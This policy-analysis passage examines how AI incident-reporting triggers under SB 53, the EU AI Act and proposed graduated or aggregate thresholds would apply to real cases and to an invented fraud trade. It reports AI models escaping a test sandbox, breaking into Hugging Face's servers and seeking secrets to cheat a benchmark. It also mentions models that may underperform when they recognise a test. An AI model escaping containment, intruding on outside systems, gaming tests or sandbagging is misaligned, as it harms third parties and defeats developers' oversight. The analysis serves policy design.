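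Read literally, the criteria would therefore require an international response to a $10,000 fraud, and the invented fraud trade could meet them thousands of times. A minimum severity level at that step would prevent this. A drafter should test a trigger on some incidents that plainly shouldn't meet it, because testing only notorious cases can't reveal false alarms.

### The Grok images

The clearest real case of small-scale misuse by many unconnected users is from January 2026. Thousands of people asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make nonconsensual sexual images of real people, some of them children. Users made the requests in public replies on X, so the images appeared there too. xAI controlled both the tool that made the images and the site that spread them.

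The often-quoted rate of about 6,700 images an hour is a peak, so multiplying it by the length of the wave would overstate the total. Even at that rate, Grok would make about 161,000 images a day and need more than twelve days to make two million. Gomez and colleagues write of "millions of images" but give no count. Millions is plausible if the wave lasted for weeks, but we can't confirm it from the peak rate. xAI has the complete record, including how many requests Grok refused. The 10% figure from AI Forensics applies only to the content it recovered, so it doesn't show how many of all the images depicted children.

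SB 53 would not have required xAI to report any of this, even if the law's $1 billion threshold had been one dollar. The law's list of conduct does not include making sexual images, and the model wasn't acting unsupervised, because users asked for each image.

The EU's definition of a serious incident fits better because it covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but a company would still have had to work out which obligation its system had breached. If OpenAI or Anthropic had made Grok, the images would not have fallen under any risk category in its own safety framework.

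Regulators acted without a catastrophic trigger and had opened investigations in twelve jurisdictions by the time of the longer report in April 2026. The EU's ban on systems that make such images began to apply eleven months after the wave. That is very slow for a victim, because nobody can recall an image once it has spread. xAI could have counted the images as Grok made them, so a trigger based on their number could have required it to act within hours.

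### The espionage campaign with Claude

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was much closer to what legislators had in mind. That September, a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. The agent explored networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and extracted data largely on its own, and people stepped in only at key decisions.

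California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, so applying it to this attack tests the law's wording, not Anthropic's compliance. The law lists cyberattacks, but only those a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. People made the key decisions in this attack, so Anthropic could argue that it didn't qualify. Under this wording, closer supervision by the spies perversely makes an attack less reportable.

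The size of the harm would be another obstacle. Gomez and colleagues mention no deaths and no loss near $1 billion. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen secrets might qualify, but someone would have to put a price on them. The longer report describes the attack in one place as crossing "a red line under SB 53", but in the summary of results the attack meets none of the conditions for immediate escalation, partly because Anthropic kept control of the model throughout. The summary fits the statute's text better.

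The EU's definition also fits this case poorly. It includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but a spy usually wants the infrastructure to keep working so he can keep reading its data. The case might instead qualify as a breach of privacy obligations. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case at Level 4 because the attackers had compromised infrastructure in several countries.

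Anthropic's policy at the time named automated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but set no threshold for them. The company still detected the campaign, disrupted it and published an account, which makes this an example of misuse that a developer may act on but doesn't have to. The case also shows the weakness of leaving the decision to the developer, since Anthropic detected, investigated and reported the misuse of its own model, and outside researchers couldn't verify its central claims.

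### Russia's influence campaign

Between 2024 and 2026 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, funded and coordinated a campaign that used generative AI to mass-produce false articles and videos. Its operatives spread them through Doppelgänger, a network of websites that imitate real news outlets. Pravda, a linked network of more than 280 sites, published articles meant to end up in the training data of AI models. NewsGuard, a company that audits media, found that ten major chatbots repeated Pravda's claims 33% of the time.

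SB 53 doesn't cover any of this, because propaganda is not on its list of conduct. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess harmful manipulation before an incident. But the definition of a serious incident doesn't mention damage to public debate or elections, so someone would have to show a breach of a particular obligation.

In the stress test, the campaign was escalated only because the assessors could connect its parts. The criteria treat two incidents as related if they occur within about 30 days of each other and share a technical cause, within about 60 days and share a setting or a group of victims, or within about 90 days and involve different models showing the same behaviour. The criteria have no way to link a new incident to earlier ones once the period has ended, so if a propaganda office stopped for four months between elections, each campaign would be assessed without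 counting the earlier ones.

Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors established the links in this case. Gomez and colleagues conclude that developers could have pooled all their data and still not seen the pattern. A trigger for influence campaigns therefore needs a way for outsiders to report evidence, because a company's own records may not be enough.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have triggered anything?

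The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 differs from these cases because no person set out to misuse a model. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's account in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, and were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test.

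Anthropic's draft federal bill, which takes its thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths from California, also includes a separate duty to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore appears to be wrong about the draft when he writes on his blog, thezvi, that the attack "would not trigger anything" without that much damage or that many deaths. The statement by Cimino that he was criticising had already mentioned this duty. For SB 53, whose text is in AGORA, a reader has to check all four kinds of critical safety incident.

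Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, and no deaths or injuries were reported. The attack's conduct probably qualifies as a materialised catastrophic risk in two ways, as an unsupervised cyberattack and as evasion of the developer's control, but the harm was far below the required figures.

The rule on deceiving the developer, which requires no harm, is therefore the only one that might apply. It excludes behaviour in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception probably wouldn't protect OpenAI, even if it argued that it had asked the models to hack and had made them readier to do so. The relevant behaviour is deceiving OpenAI, which a hacking benchmark isn't designed to elicit.

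It is harder to show that the models deceived OpenAI. A model can escape from a test environment by force, without deceiving anyone. The stolen credentials were used to get into Hugging Face's computers, which doesn't show that the models deceived OpenAI's staff. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape. If those signs were in plain view, they suggest poor monitoring more than deception. Evidence that the models had disguised their activity from OpenAI would change this assessment. The rule also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and an AI system breaking into another company through an unknown flaw is fairly strong evidence of that.

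Mowshowitz is therefore right about every condition that depends on harm, but his claim is too strong for SB 53 as a whole. The law also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, including the part on models that evade oversight during internal use. A developer that fails to can face a civil penalty however little damage results, though the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

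SB 53's whistleblower rules use a second, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which counts access to a model's weights if it leads to property loss. Gomez and colleagues cite the whistleblower section when they discuss reporting, but the narrower definition governs what a developer must report. The wider one only helps determine which employees are protected.

The stress test's criteria would probably have triggered immediate escalation of the attack, because they don't require confirmed harm when a system evades its developer's control. But that depends on what counts as evading control. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects to the phrase "loss of human control". She thinks people are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward in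 a system that was doing its assigned task. An assessor who agreed might hesitate to say the models "evaded" control, although they did leave the environment that OpenAI had tried to keep them in.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This trigger has no dollar threshold and would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover a thief who uses a released model, because it applies only to models in training or evaluation.

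The lawmakers who wrote the Californian, New York and Illinois laws also responded. In September they asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent checks, because they expected the technology to move faster than governments. They said the pact should not replace legislation.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", so he is alleging a pattern, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't allow. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's models had also escaped their tests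 and broken into three outside organisations.

A court has yet to decide whether the claims are sound, but general law let the attorney general act on an incident far below the catastrophic thresholds. That supports the argument that other rules can cover the gap, though a suit filed four months later is a poor substitute for a report within 15 days. Mowshowitz notes that eight states suing OpenAI have gone further and asked for an order against testing advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

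| Case | SB 53 incident report | EU "serious incident" | Criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Who responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images, January 2026 | Not triggered: conduct not listed | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights obligations | Escalate, because harm crossed borders | Regulators in twelve jurisdictions; EU legislators |
| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | Probably not: people made key decisions, and no harm on the required scale was reported | Unclear: spying need not disrupt infrastructure | Escalate, at Level 4 | Anthropic |
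| Russian influence campaign, 2024–2026 | Not triggered: conduct not listed | Unclear: requires a breach of a specific obligation | Escalate, on combined harm | Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors, who identified it |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Only if the models deceived OpenAI | Unclear: the harm to property would have to be serious | Probably escalate at once, for evading control | Hugging Face, which contained it; OpenAI; California's attorney general |

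## Write a trigger with several levels

SB 53 did not require a report of the Grok images, while the criteria from Gomez and colleagues, read literally, would involve other governments in responding to a $10,000 fraud. A single threshold easily produces both kinds of error, because one duty has to suit every incident above it. A graduated trigger has several levels, each with its own duty, so that small harm leads to a small response.

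Writing one takes four steps:

1. Choose the scale: capability, severity or expected harm.
2. Place the levels on it.
3. Attach a duty to each level.
4. State who decides that a model or an incident has reached a level, and on what evidence.

### Choosing the scale and placing the levels

A capability scale works before release, while a severity scale grades incidents after they happen. Expected harm is the best measure for fraud because it accounts for the number of attempts, but it depends on estimates that a company can dispute.

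A trigger's levels have to rise with the harm it is meant to prevent. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. One of its proposed measures is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI describes as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity might suit limits on superintelligence, but it would be little help in judging the risk of fraud, because a model far below the first threshold can already write fraudulent letters.

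For severity, Raman and colleagues recommend graded steps, such as 0 to 10 deaths and then 11 to 100. Tenfold steps also work well for financial losses when the estimates are rough. If losses are spread evenly over such a scale, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two falls on the right level about 70% of the time, whereas it would always fall on the wrong level if each step only doubled.

Raman and colleagues would also set a firm threshold earlier for threats whose defences are slow to build. They suggest a more adaptive approach to cyberattacks because software patches are faster and cheaper than physical defences against biological weapons. By the same reasoning, the first level that triggers demanding duties for fraud can be fairly high, provided that lighter duties start well below it.

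### Levels that are all catastrophic

OpenAI's trigger has two levels, High and Critical, but both concern what the company calls severe harm, far above SB 53's figures. For biological weapons, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention.

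Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons had the same weakness in spring 2026. Anterola and colleagues quote the lower level, CB-1, as covering weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The upper level, CB-2, covered damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) lists a Medium level for Microsoft, below High and Critical, but even Medium covers helping an expert develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

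Such levels can leave a gap even for weapons. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their own biological level for attacks that would kill orders of magnitude more people than SB 53's figure of 50.

A five-level severity scale can cover much less severe harms. The scale that Gomez and colleagues tested starts at negligible harm, but its three lowest levels don't trigger any duty of their own.

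OpenAI's first framework also had Low and Medium levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the cut to two levels as a way to tie each one to "specific operational commitments". thezvi grants that the lower levels could seem useless, since everyone accepted the release of Medium models and every decent model would soon be at least Medium. He would have kept them because they helped people think about how dangerous each model was. OpenAI was right that a level needs a duty, but it could have kept the lower levels and given them duties that take little work.

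### Matching the duty to the level

A duty at a low level has to be a small burden, such as keeping a record or notifying a regulator, because developers will reach that level often and sometimes by mistake. Restricting access or withdrawing a function also hurts honest customers, so it belongs at a high level.

Monitoring can also take a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company might accept that for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but probably not for every model that can write a letter.

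For a costly duty, the drafter can calculate how much it has to achieve:

share of the harm that may remain = limit ÷ expected harm without the duty.

Anterola and colleagues' central estimate of the harm added by public access was $67.9 billion a year. To keep that harm below $1 billion a year, a safeguard would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They judge that ordinary safeguards would not achieve this for the most advanced models. Serving only customers whose identity the developer has checked might be enough, but that result depends heavily on the study's assumptions. They treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors and how often users evade monitoring.

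For example, in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers, CNA reported.

The same level can also carry different duties for different risks. At its High level, OpenAI requires only security controls for a model that speeds up AI research, but it also requires safeguards against misuse for a model that helps with cyberattacks. A drafter can likewise require more when the danger comes from users than when it comes from theft of the model.

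### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, the leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. All three are part of the company that wants to release the model.

Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. The survey was about setting thresholds, but the case for outsiders is at least as strong for judging whether a model has reached one. Raman and colleagues also want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on the result.

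Many current levels fail that test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies describe the help a model must give as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but these words have no agreed meaning. It recommends judging biological risk on the cumulative evidence of several evaluations. This reduces the effect of one flawed evaluation, but it also leaves more room for judgement, which makes it easier for a company to reach the conclusion it prefers.

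### A family of levels for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to write levels that outsiders could check. Their scale runs from models that help with a multi-step attack, through models that find software flaws by themselves, to models that break into well-defended targets unaided. The test for the lowest level is the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model reaches that level when it completes the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero.

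They prefer this to a fixed rate such as 5% because a company would find it harder to dispute. It also marks a real change, since no model before 2026 had completed the attack. The level doesn't depend on their estimates of harm, so it would remain valid even if those estimates were badly wrong.

A model's test result depends on how many tokens it may use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A company could therefore keep a model's result below the trigger level by setting a low limit, so Anterola and colleagues fix both the limit, at 100 million tokens, and the software that runs the test.

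They also require the company to fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise it could stop while the count was still zero. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 40% chance in ten. Test conditions varied in the results available so far. GPT-4o had a tenth of the budget, and Claude Opus 4.5 had fifteen attempts where other models had ten.

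The higher levels are less fully developed. For finding and exploiting software flaws, Anterola and colleagues suggest a set of 1,507 tasks based on real cases. The best success rate on these tasks was about 20%, but they set no pass mark. They consider this level already reached for open-source software, where one automated system had found 203 previously unknown flaws. They also call a completed simulated attack both the lowest level and the "end-to-end" level, which by their own description belongs at the top, so a drafter who adopts these levels should settle their order first.

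### What counts as reaching a level

Anterola and colleagues don't want the lowest level to depend on one lucky attempt, so they require the lower bound of a Clopper–Pearson interval to exceed zero. This interval is the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with a test result.

The rule doesn't have the effect they want. In a 95% interval, the lower bound is the success rate p at which a result at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. For one success in n attempts, this gives

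1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/n).

This lower bound is above zero for every n. It is 0.25% for ten attempts and 0.0025% for a thousand. With no successes, the bound is zero. The condition "the lower bound exceeds zero" is therefore met exactly when at least one attempt succeeds, even if only by luck.

Setting a level at the first success is defensible, because one complete attack proves that the model can carry it out. The drafter should then write "at least one success" and leave out an interval that only appears to add caution. A stricter rule needs a bound above zero. The table gives the 95% intervals for ten attempts.

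| Successes in 10 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 44.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 65.2% |
| 4 | 12.2% | 73.8% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 87.8% |

GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice in ten attempts, so it would not meet a rule that required a lower bound on the success rate above 5%. Three successes in ten would meet it. The same success rate over more attempts would also meet it, since 4 in 20 has a lower bound of 5.7%. A rule set at 10% would require 4 in 10, or 10 in 50. Mythos Preview, with 6 in 10, would meet either rule.

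A stricter lower bound avoids false alarms, but it requires proof of danger before anyone has to act. A company that made only a few attempts could avoid having to act because its results would be too uncertain to prove danger.

### Safety margins and their cost

Raman and colleagues propose that uncertainty should count against the developer. One test they suggest is whether the upper end of the interval is below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer should collect a larger sample.

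They also recommend setting the threshold well short of the harm. For knowledge about weapons, it might be halfway to the level of a human expert, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. If the unacceptable outcome is a model that copies itself, the threshold should come several levels earlier. They recommend these margins mainly because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and because users could get round virtually all the safeguards that existed in early 2025.

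OpenAI left a margin of this kind with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until 1 September.

Proving a margin can take many attempts. Suppose a developer must show that a model completes the simulated attack less than 5% of the time. If the model failed all of its first ten attempts, the upper bound on its success rate would still be 30.8%. The developer would need 72 attempts with no successes, which would take up to 7.2 billion tokens instead of 1 billion. Even a model with a true success rate of 1% would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in those 72 attempts. With one success, the developer would need 110 attempts in total.

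Customers also lose out if a harmless model arrives late or with fewer functions. They lose much less if the first duty after crossing the line is light. Raman and colleagues point out that not every threshold has to halt development, and that some may only require more risk management. They also warn against setting the line so low that anything detectable counts as intolerable, because that would punish developers for measuring carefully. A small increase in capability should lead to more testing.

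### Four levels for the invented fraud trade

Suppose the thieves in the invented fraud trade spread their work evenly over ten developers, one of which has 50 million accounts. That developer's share is 800,000 attempts, 40,000 thefts and $200 million a year. If each account used for fraud makes 200 attempts a year, the thieves have 4,000 accounts there, and each brings in $50,000 a year.

The developer can't see the thefts, but it can estimate the number of accounts involved. Every three months, an outside auditor draws a random sample of 5 million accounts, runs a detection program on them, has people check the results, and multiplies the number of confirmed cases by ten. The figures in the scheme below are invented. Each level keeps the duties of the levels beneath it.

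| Level | Accounts used for fraud | Expected losses a year | Duty | Figure that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $1 million | Close the accounts and keep a record of each case | Upper end of the estimate |
| 2 | 200 | $10 million | Within 30 days, send totals and the thieves' methods to the regulator and the banks | Upper end of the estimate |
| 3 | 2,000 | $100 million | Within 30 days, require identity checks for bulk messages and voice cloning | Central estimate |
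| 4 | 20,000 | $1 billion | Withdraw those functions from public use until the count has stayed below 2,000 for two quarters | Lower end of the estimate |

The last column requires stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. At Level 1 the auditor might find only two accounts in the sample, which makes the estimate very uncertain, but a mistake would only add some record-keeping. At Level 4 a mistake would deprive honest customers of a useful function, so even the lower end of the estimate must pass the line. Using the lower end there suits fraud because banks can refund much of the loss. For a biological weapon, the drafter should use the upper end at every level.

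In this example the auditor would find about 400 accounts and estimate 4,000, give or take 10%. That puts the developer clearly at Level 3, so it must check identities. The other nine developers have the same share of the trade, so if they are the same size, they must check identities too. Under a $1 billion trigger that counted each company's yearly losses separately, none of them would have had to act.

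The developer would have to halve the fraud to fall below Level 3, and cut it by 95% to fall below Level 2. If the thieves moved the whole trade to this developer, they would use 40,000 accounts there, and the developer would reach Level 4.

The $50,000 per account is the least reliable figure. If a new model doubled the thieves' success rate, they would steal $400 million through the same 4,000 accounts, and the developer would still be at Level 3. Someone should check the figure against bank records every year. The detection program will also miss some accounts. If it missed half of the 4,000, the estimate would be 2,000, exactly at the threshold. The auditor could measure the share it misses by planting test accounts that imitate swindlers.

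The losses also include money that the thieves would have stolen without AI. This hardly matters for keeping records, but it matters a great deal at Level 4, because withdrawing a function can prevent only the losses that AI added. If AI accounted for 40% of the losses, withdrawal at $1 billion would prevent at most $400 million a year. A drafter should compare that with what honest customers would lose, and might decide to set a higher threshold for Level 4.

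### How levels fail

**Results cluster just under a line.** In Anthropic's trials on biological protocols, Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while Anthropic had set its signal at 2. The trials were small and the next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, so these results aren't evidence that anyone adjusted them. But an outsider can't tell whether a near miss was arranged. A model may also do worse when it recognises a test, and for that case OpenAI suggests using a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

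In the fraud scheme, a developer with 2,050 accounts could close 100 just before the count. Counting on unannounced dates would make this harder, and publishing the exact number would let readers see if a company always stopped at 1,950. It would help more to increase the share of customers who need an identity check gradually as the number of accounts rises from 200 to 2,000, because a developer would then gain little by staying just below any one figure.

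**A company moves the level after the fact.** In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, on a literal reading of CB-2, many models already gave the "significant help" it described. It thought the wording failed to capture the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise it. Anthropic (2026) lists a new version of the threshold from 26 May, revised "to better track the threat model of concern". The change may well have been an improvement, since a level that every model exceeds doesn't help distinguish between them. But the company changed its own test when its models were close to the old level or, on a literal reading, already past it.

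A level can also change without anyone editing it if the developer's baseline is the set of other tools available today. A baseline fixed to a past year prevents this, though the Frontier Model Forum worries that it may become too rigid as other risks change.

A drafter can't rule out revisions and shouldn't try, because some levels will turn out to be badly placed. But she can require the company to keep applying the old wording to any model it has already begun to test, and to publish how its recent models would score under both versions. Readers could then see whether the new wording exempted any of those models.

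**The regulator receives too many reports.** If developers had to report every theft in the invented trade, the regulator would receive about 1,100 reports a day. If ten developers sent quarterly totals instead, it would receive 40 reports a year. Developers should report an individual theft only when someone would act on that one case, such as when it uses a new method that banks need to block at once.

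**The duty is too weak to matter.** *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't state how much assurance its safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". It also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. A duty to "improve fraud safeguards" would have the same fault. "Reduce the number of accounts used for fraud below 2,000 within two quarters, or withdraw voice cloning" specifies a result, a deadline and a consequence.

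Someone also has to be able to enforce the duty. Anterola and colleagues think their cyber level can be checked but not yet enforced, because no existing body can impose a shared level on several companies. SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. A company might therefore make the four fraud levels binding in California by putting them in its framework, although it could argue that the law covers only the framework's parts about catastrophic risk.

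## Write a trigger that adds incidents together

The four levels proposed for the invented fraud trade depend on a count of accounts at one developer, so the thieves could bring every count down by spreading the same thefts over more developers. An aggregate trigger can close that gap if it covers all the developers together. The drafter has five choices to make:

1. What links the incidents: the same actor, method, model or root cause.
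2. The period over which to add them up.
3. The unit of harm, such as dollars, victims or images.
4. Who keeps the count.
5. What someone must do when the count reaches the limit.

Lawmakers have already made these choices for bank IT failures and cash deposits, and international lawyers argue about similar ones for armed attacks.

### Repeated IT failures at banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies to report major IT incidents. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a major incident must affect critical services. It must also either involve a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses or pass at least two of a list of thresholds. The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, an impact in two or more member states, and costs and losses above €100,000.

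Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

- they have happened at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they pass the test for a major incident.

Companies must look for such repeats every month. According to the regulation, recurring incidents can indicate significant weaknesses in how a company manages its risks.

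Suppose a bank's payment app fails three times in five months because of the same faulty update. Each failure costs €40,000 and affects customers in two countries. Each passes only the threshold for geographical spread, so none is major on its own. Together they cost €120,000, which passes a second threshold, so the bank must report them. It does so in aggregated form, under a companion rule reproduced in Springlex's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025). The EU has used almost the same wording under NIS2, its general cybersecurity law, but that version, in Springlex's *Recurring incidents* (2024), tests the combined incidents by financial loss alone.

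A drafter could copy most of this, but the rule works partly because the failures happen inside the bank's own systems. The bank sees every failure, knows what it cost and can usually find the fault. An AI developer sees the swindler's letters but not the thefts. "Root cause" is also harder to apply to a crime. The cause of a theft might be the model's ability to imitate a voice, a trick for getting round its safeguards, or the gang that used it. The rule also has each company look only for its own recurring incidents. If one supplier's faulty software caused small failures at ten banks, no bank would have to add the others' losses to its own.

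### Cash deposits and the ban on splitting them

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer could otherwise avoid the report by making two deposits of $6,000, so eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat multiple transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 in or out on one business day. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count toward the total.

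Even this link can be hard to apply. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, has had to issue guidance on businesses with a common owner. One ruling concerned an owner of three companies who regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses.

A customer can get round the one-day period by depositing $9,900 on each of five business days, which adds up to $49,500 without triggering a currency report. Congress therefore made such splitting a crime. The statute in govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids structuring transactions with one or more banks to evade a report. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The definition of structuring quoted by the FFIEC, a council of federal banking regulators, covers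 any amount of cash, on one or more days, whether the customer acts alone or with others.

The two rules also differ in what the bank must know. It has to add up a day's cash transactions only if it "has knowledge" that they are linked. But it must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a customer is evading the rules. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) adds that a bank needs systems for identifying such transactions. A drafter should copy this second standard, because a developer that had to count only the misuse it already knew about would have a reason not to look for more.

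The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. First, a bank checks who its customers are and sees their money, while a swindler may be able to open ten chatbot accounts under ten names. Second, the ban on splitting depends on the customer's purpose. It would cover a criminal who divides his ransomware project into small requests, but not most of the hypothetical thieves, who take $5,000 because that is what their victims have and don't know about the $1 billion limit.

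The developer is the party with a reason to evade an AI trigger, so an anti-splitting clause should forbid developers from dividing one campaign into several "incidents", or moving a product into a subsidiary, to stay below the limit. The equivalent of the rule on bank branches is to count all of a developer's products and subsidiaries together.

### Small attacks that add up to an armed attack

Under the UN Charter, a state may defend itself by force against an "armed attack". Some governments and lawyers argue that a series of minor attacks, each too small to qualify, can together count as one. This "accumulation-of-events" argument once had little support, but has gained some as governments have faced repeated terrorist attacks from abroad. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* cites the international lawyer Dinstein, who refers to several International Court of Justice judgments in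 which a series of acts could together be regarded as an armed attack.

NATO applied the idea to cyberattacks in its *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021), which recognises that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. Member states could then invoke Article 5, the alliance's mutual defence clause. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, would decide case by case. The communiqué sets no number of attacks, no period and no amount of damage.

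That vagueness is useful to a military alliance, because an enemy who doesn't know where the line is can't stay just below it. It would be a serious fault in a rule for developers, who need to know in advance what will trigger a duty. A company that judged its own product case by case could also always find a reason to wait. Reaching NATO's threshold lets members decide whether to respond, while a safety trigger should oblige somebody to act.

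The argument also depends on there being an attacker, either a state or an organised group, against whom the victim can defend itself. It therefore applies much better to the propaganda office, whose campaign has one author, than to thousands of unconnected scammers.

| Choice | DORA | US currency reporting | NATO's 2021 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Same apparent root cause | Same person | No rule |
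| Period | Six months | One business day; the ban on splitting has no such limit | No rule |
| Unit | Several, including clients and losses | Dollars in cash | "Impact" |
| Who counts | Each financial company | Each bank | The North Atlantic Council decides |
| At the limit | One combined report | A report; possible prosecution for splitting | Possible collective defence |

### Choosing the link

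To cover the fraud trade, a rule would have to combine small crimes by unconnected offenders across several companies, and none of these rules does. The AI Act comes somewhat closer. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) quote a definition that groups infringements if the same operator commits them at the same time in at least three member states and they have common features, such as the same unlawful practice. One company that ran an illegal nudifier app in three countries could meet that definition, but the users of a general chatbot could not.

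The choice of link also affects which response makes sense, as the fraud trade shows.

| Link | What it combines | What it misses | Natural response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | One gang's 50,000 thefts | The other 350,000 | Close the gang's accounts at every developer |
| Method | All thefts that use a cloned voice | Thieves who go back to writing letters | Restrict voice cloning and warn the banks |
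| Model | All thefts that use one model | Thieves who change models | Restrict or retrain that model |
| Root cause | All thefts that rely on one way round the safeguards | Thefts that need no such trick | Fix the flaw |

For ordinary fraud, the method is probably the best way to link incidents. It still links them when thieves switch models, and it points to something that developers and banks can do. However, a method can be defined as broadly as "deception" or as narrowly as "calls that imitate a grandson". The trigger itself should define it, because developers would have a reason to choose narrow categories.

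### The period and the unit of harm

A rolling period is safer than a calendar year. Suppose the fraud trade starts in August, takes $167 million a month and stops at the end of April. It takes about $1.5 billion in nine months, $835 million in the first calendar year and $668 million in the second. The total would never reach a limit of $1 billion per calendar year, but it would reach a limit of $1 billion in any twelve consecutive months by the end of January.

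A limit measured over a long period can be slow to detect a sudden wave of incidents. If thieves took $900 million in one month and then stopped, the losses would not reach the twelve-month limit. The drafter can add a second limit for short periods, such as $250 million in a month.

Theft can be measured in dollars, but images made without consent need a count of images or victims. The drafter should state whether someone harmed twice counts as one victim or two. DORA uses several units, but it usually requires two thresholds to be passed, which would make a fraud trigger hard to meet. A fraud victim may lose her savings without suffering any other harm that the trigger measures, so passing one threshold should be enough.

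Two of DORA's accounting rules are worth copying. First, companies calculate their losses before deducting any money they recover. Otherwise, prompt refunds by the banks would keep the thefts from counting toward the trigger. Second, a company that can't determine exactly how many clients were affected must estimate the number from comparable periods, so it can't leave the number out because records are missing.

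### Six months to $1 billion

The invented trade takes $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. Whether it exceeds a limit of $1 billion in twelve months depends on whose losses count.

| Losses counted | Twelve-month total | When the total reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All losses, across all developers | $2 billion | After six months |
| Only the 30% attributable to AI | $600 million | Never |
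| All losses, shared equally by three developers and counted separately | $667 million each | Never |
| The 30%, counted separately for the three developers | $200 million each | Never |

The drafter could defend counting only the losses that AI added, but the trigger would then depend on AI's share of the losses, which nobody can measure well. At 30% the trigger never applies, while at 60% it applies after ten months, so a developer would naturally argue for the lower figure. If the drafter chose the $1 billion limit with total losses in mind, she should also lower it when she counts only added losses. With a limit of $300 million and added losses growing by $50 million a month, the trigger again applies after six months. It would be simpler to use total losses for a duty to report, and added losses only for duties that take something away from honest customers.

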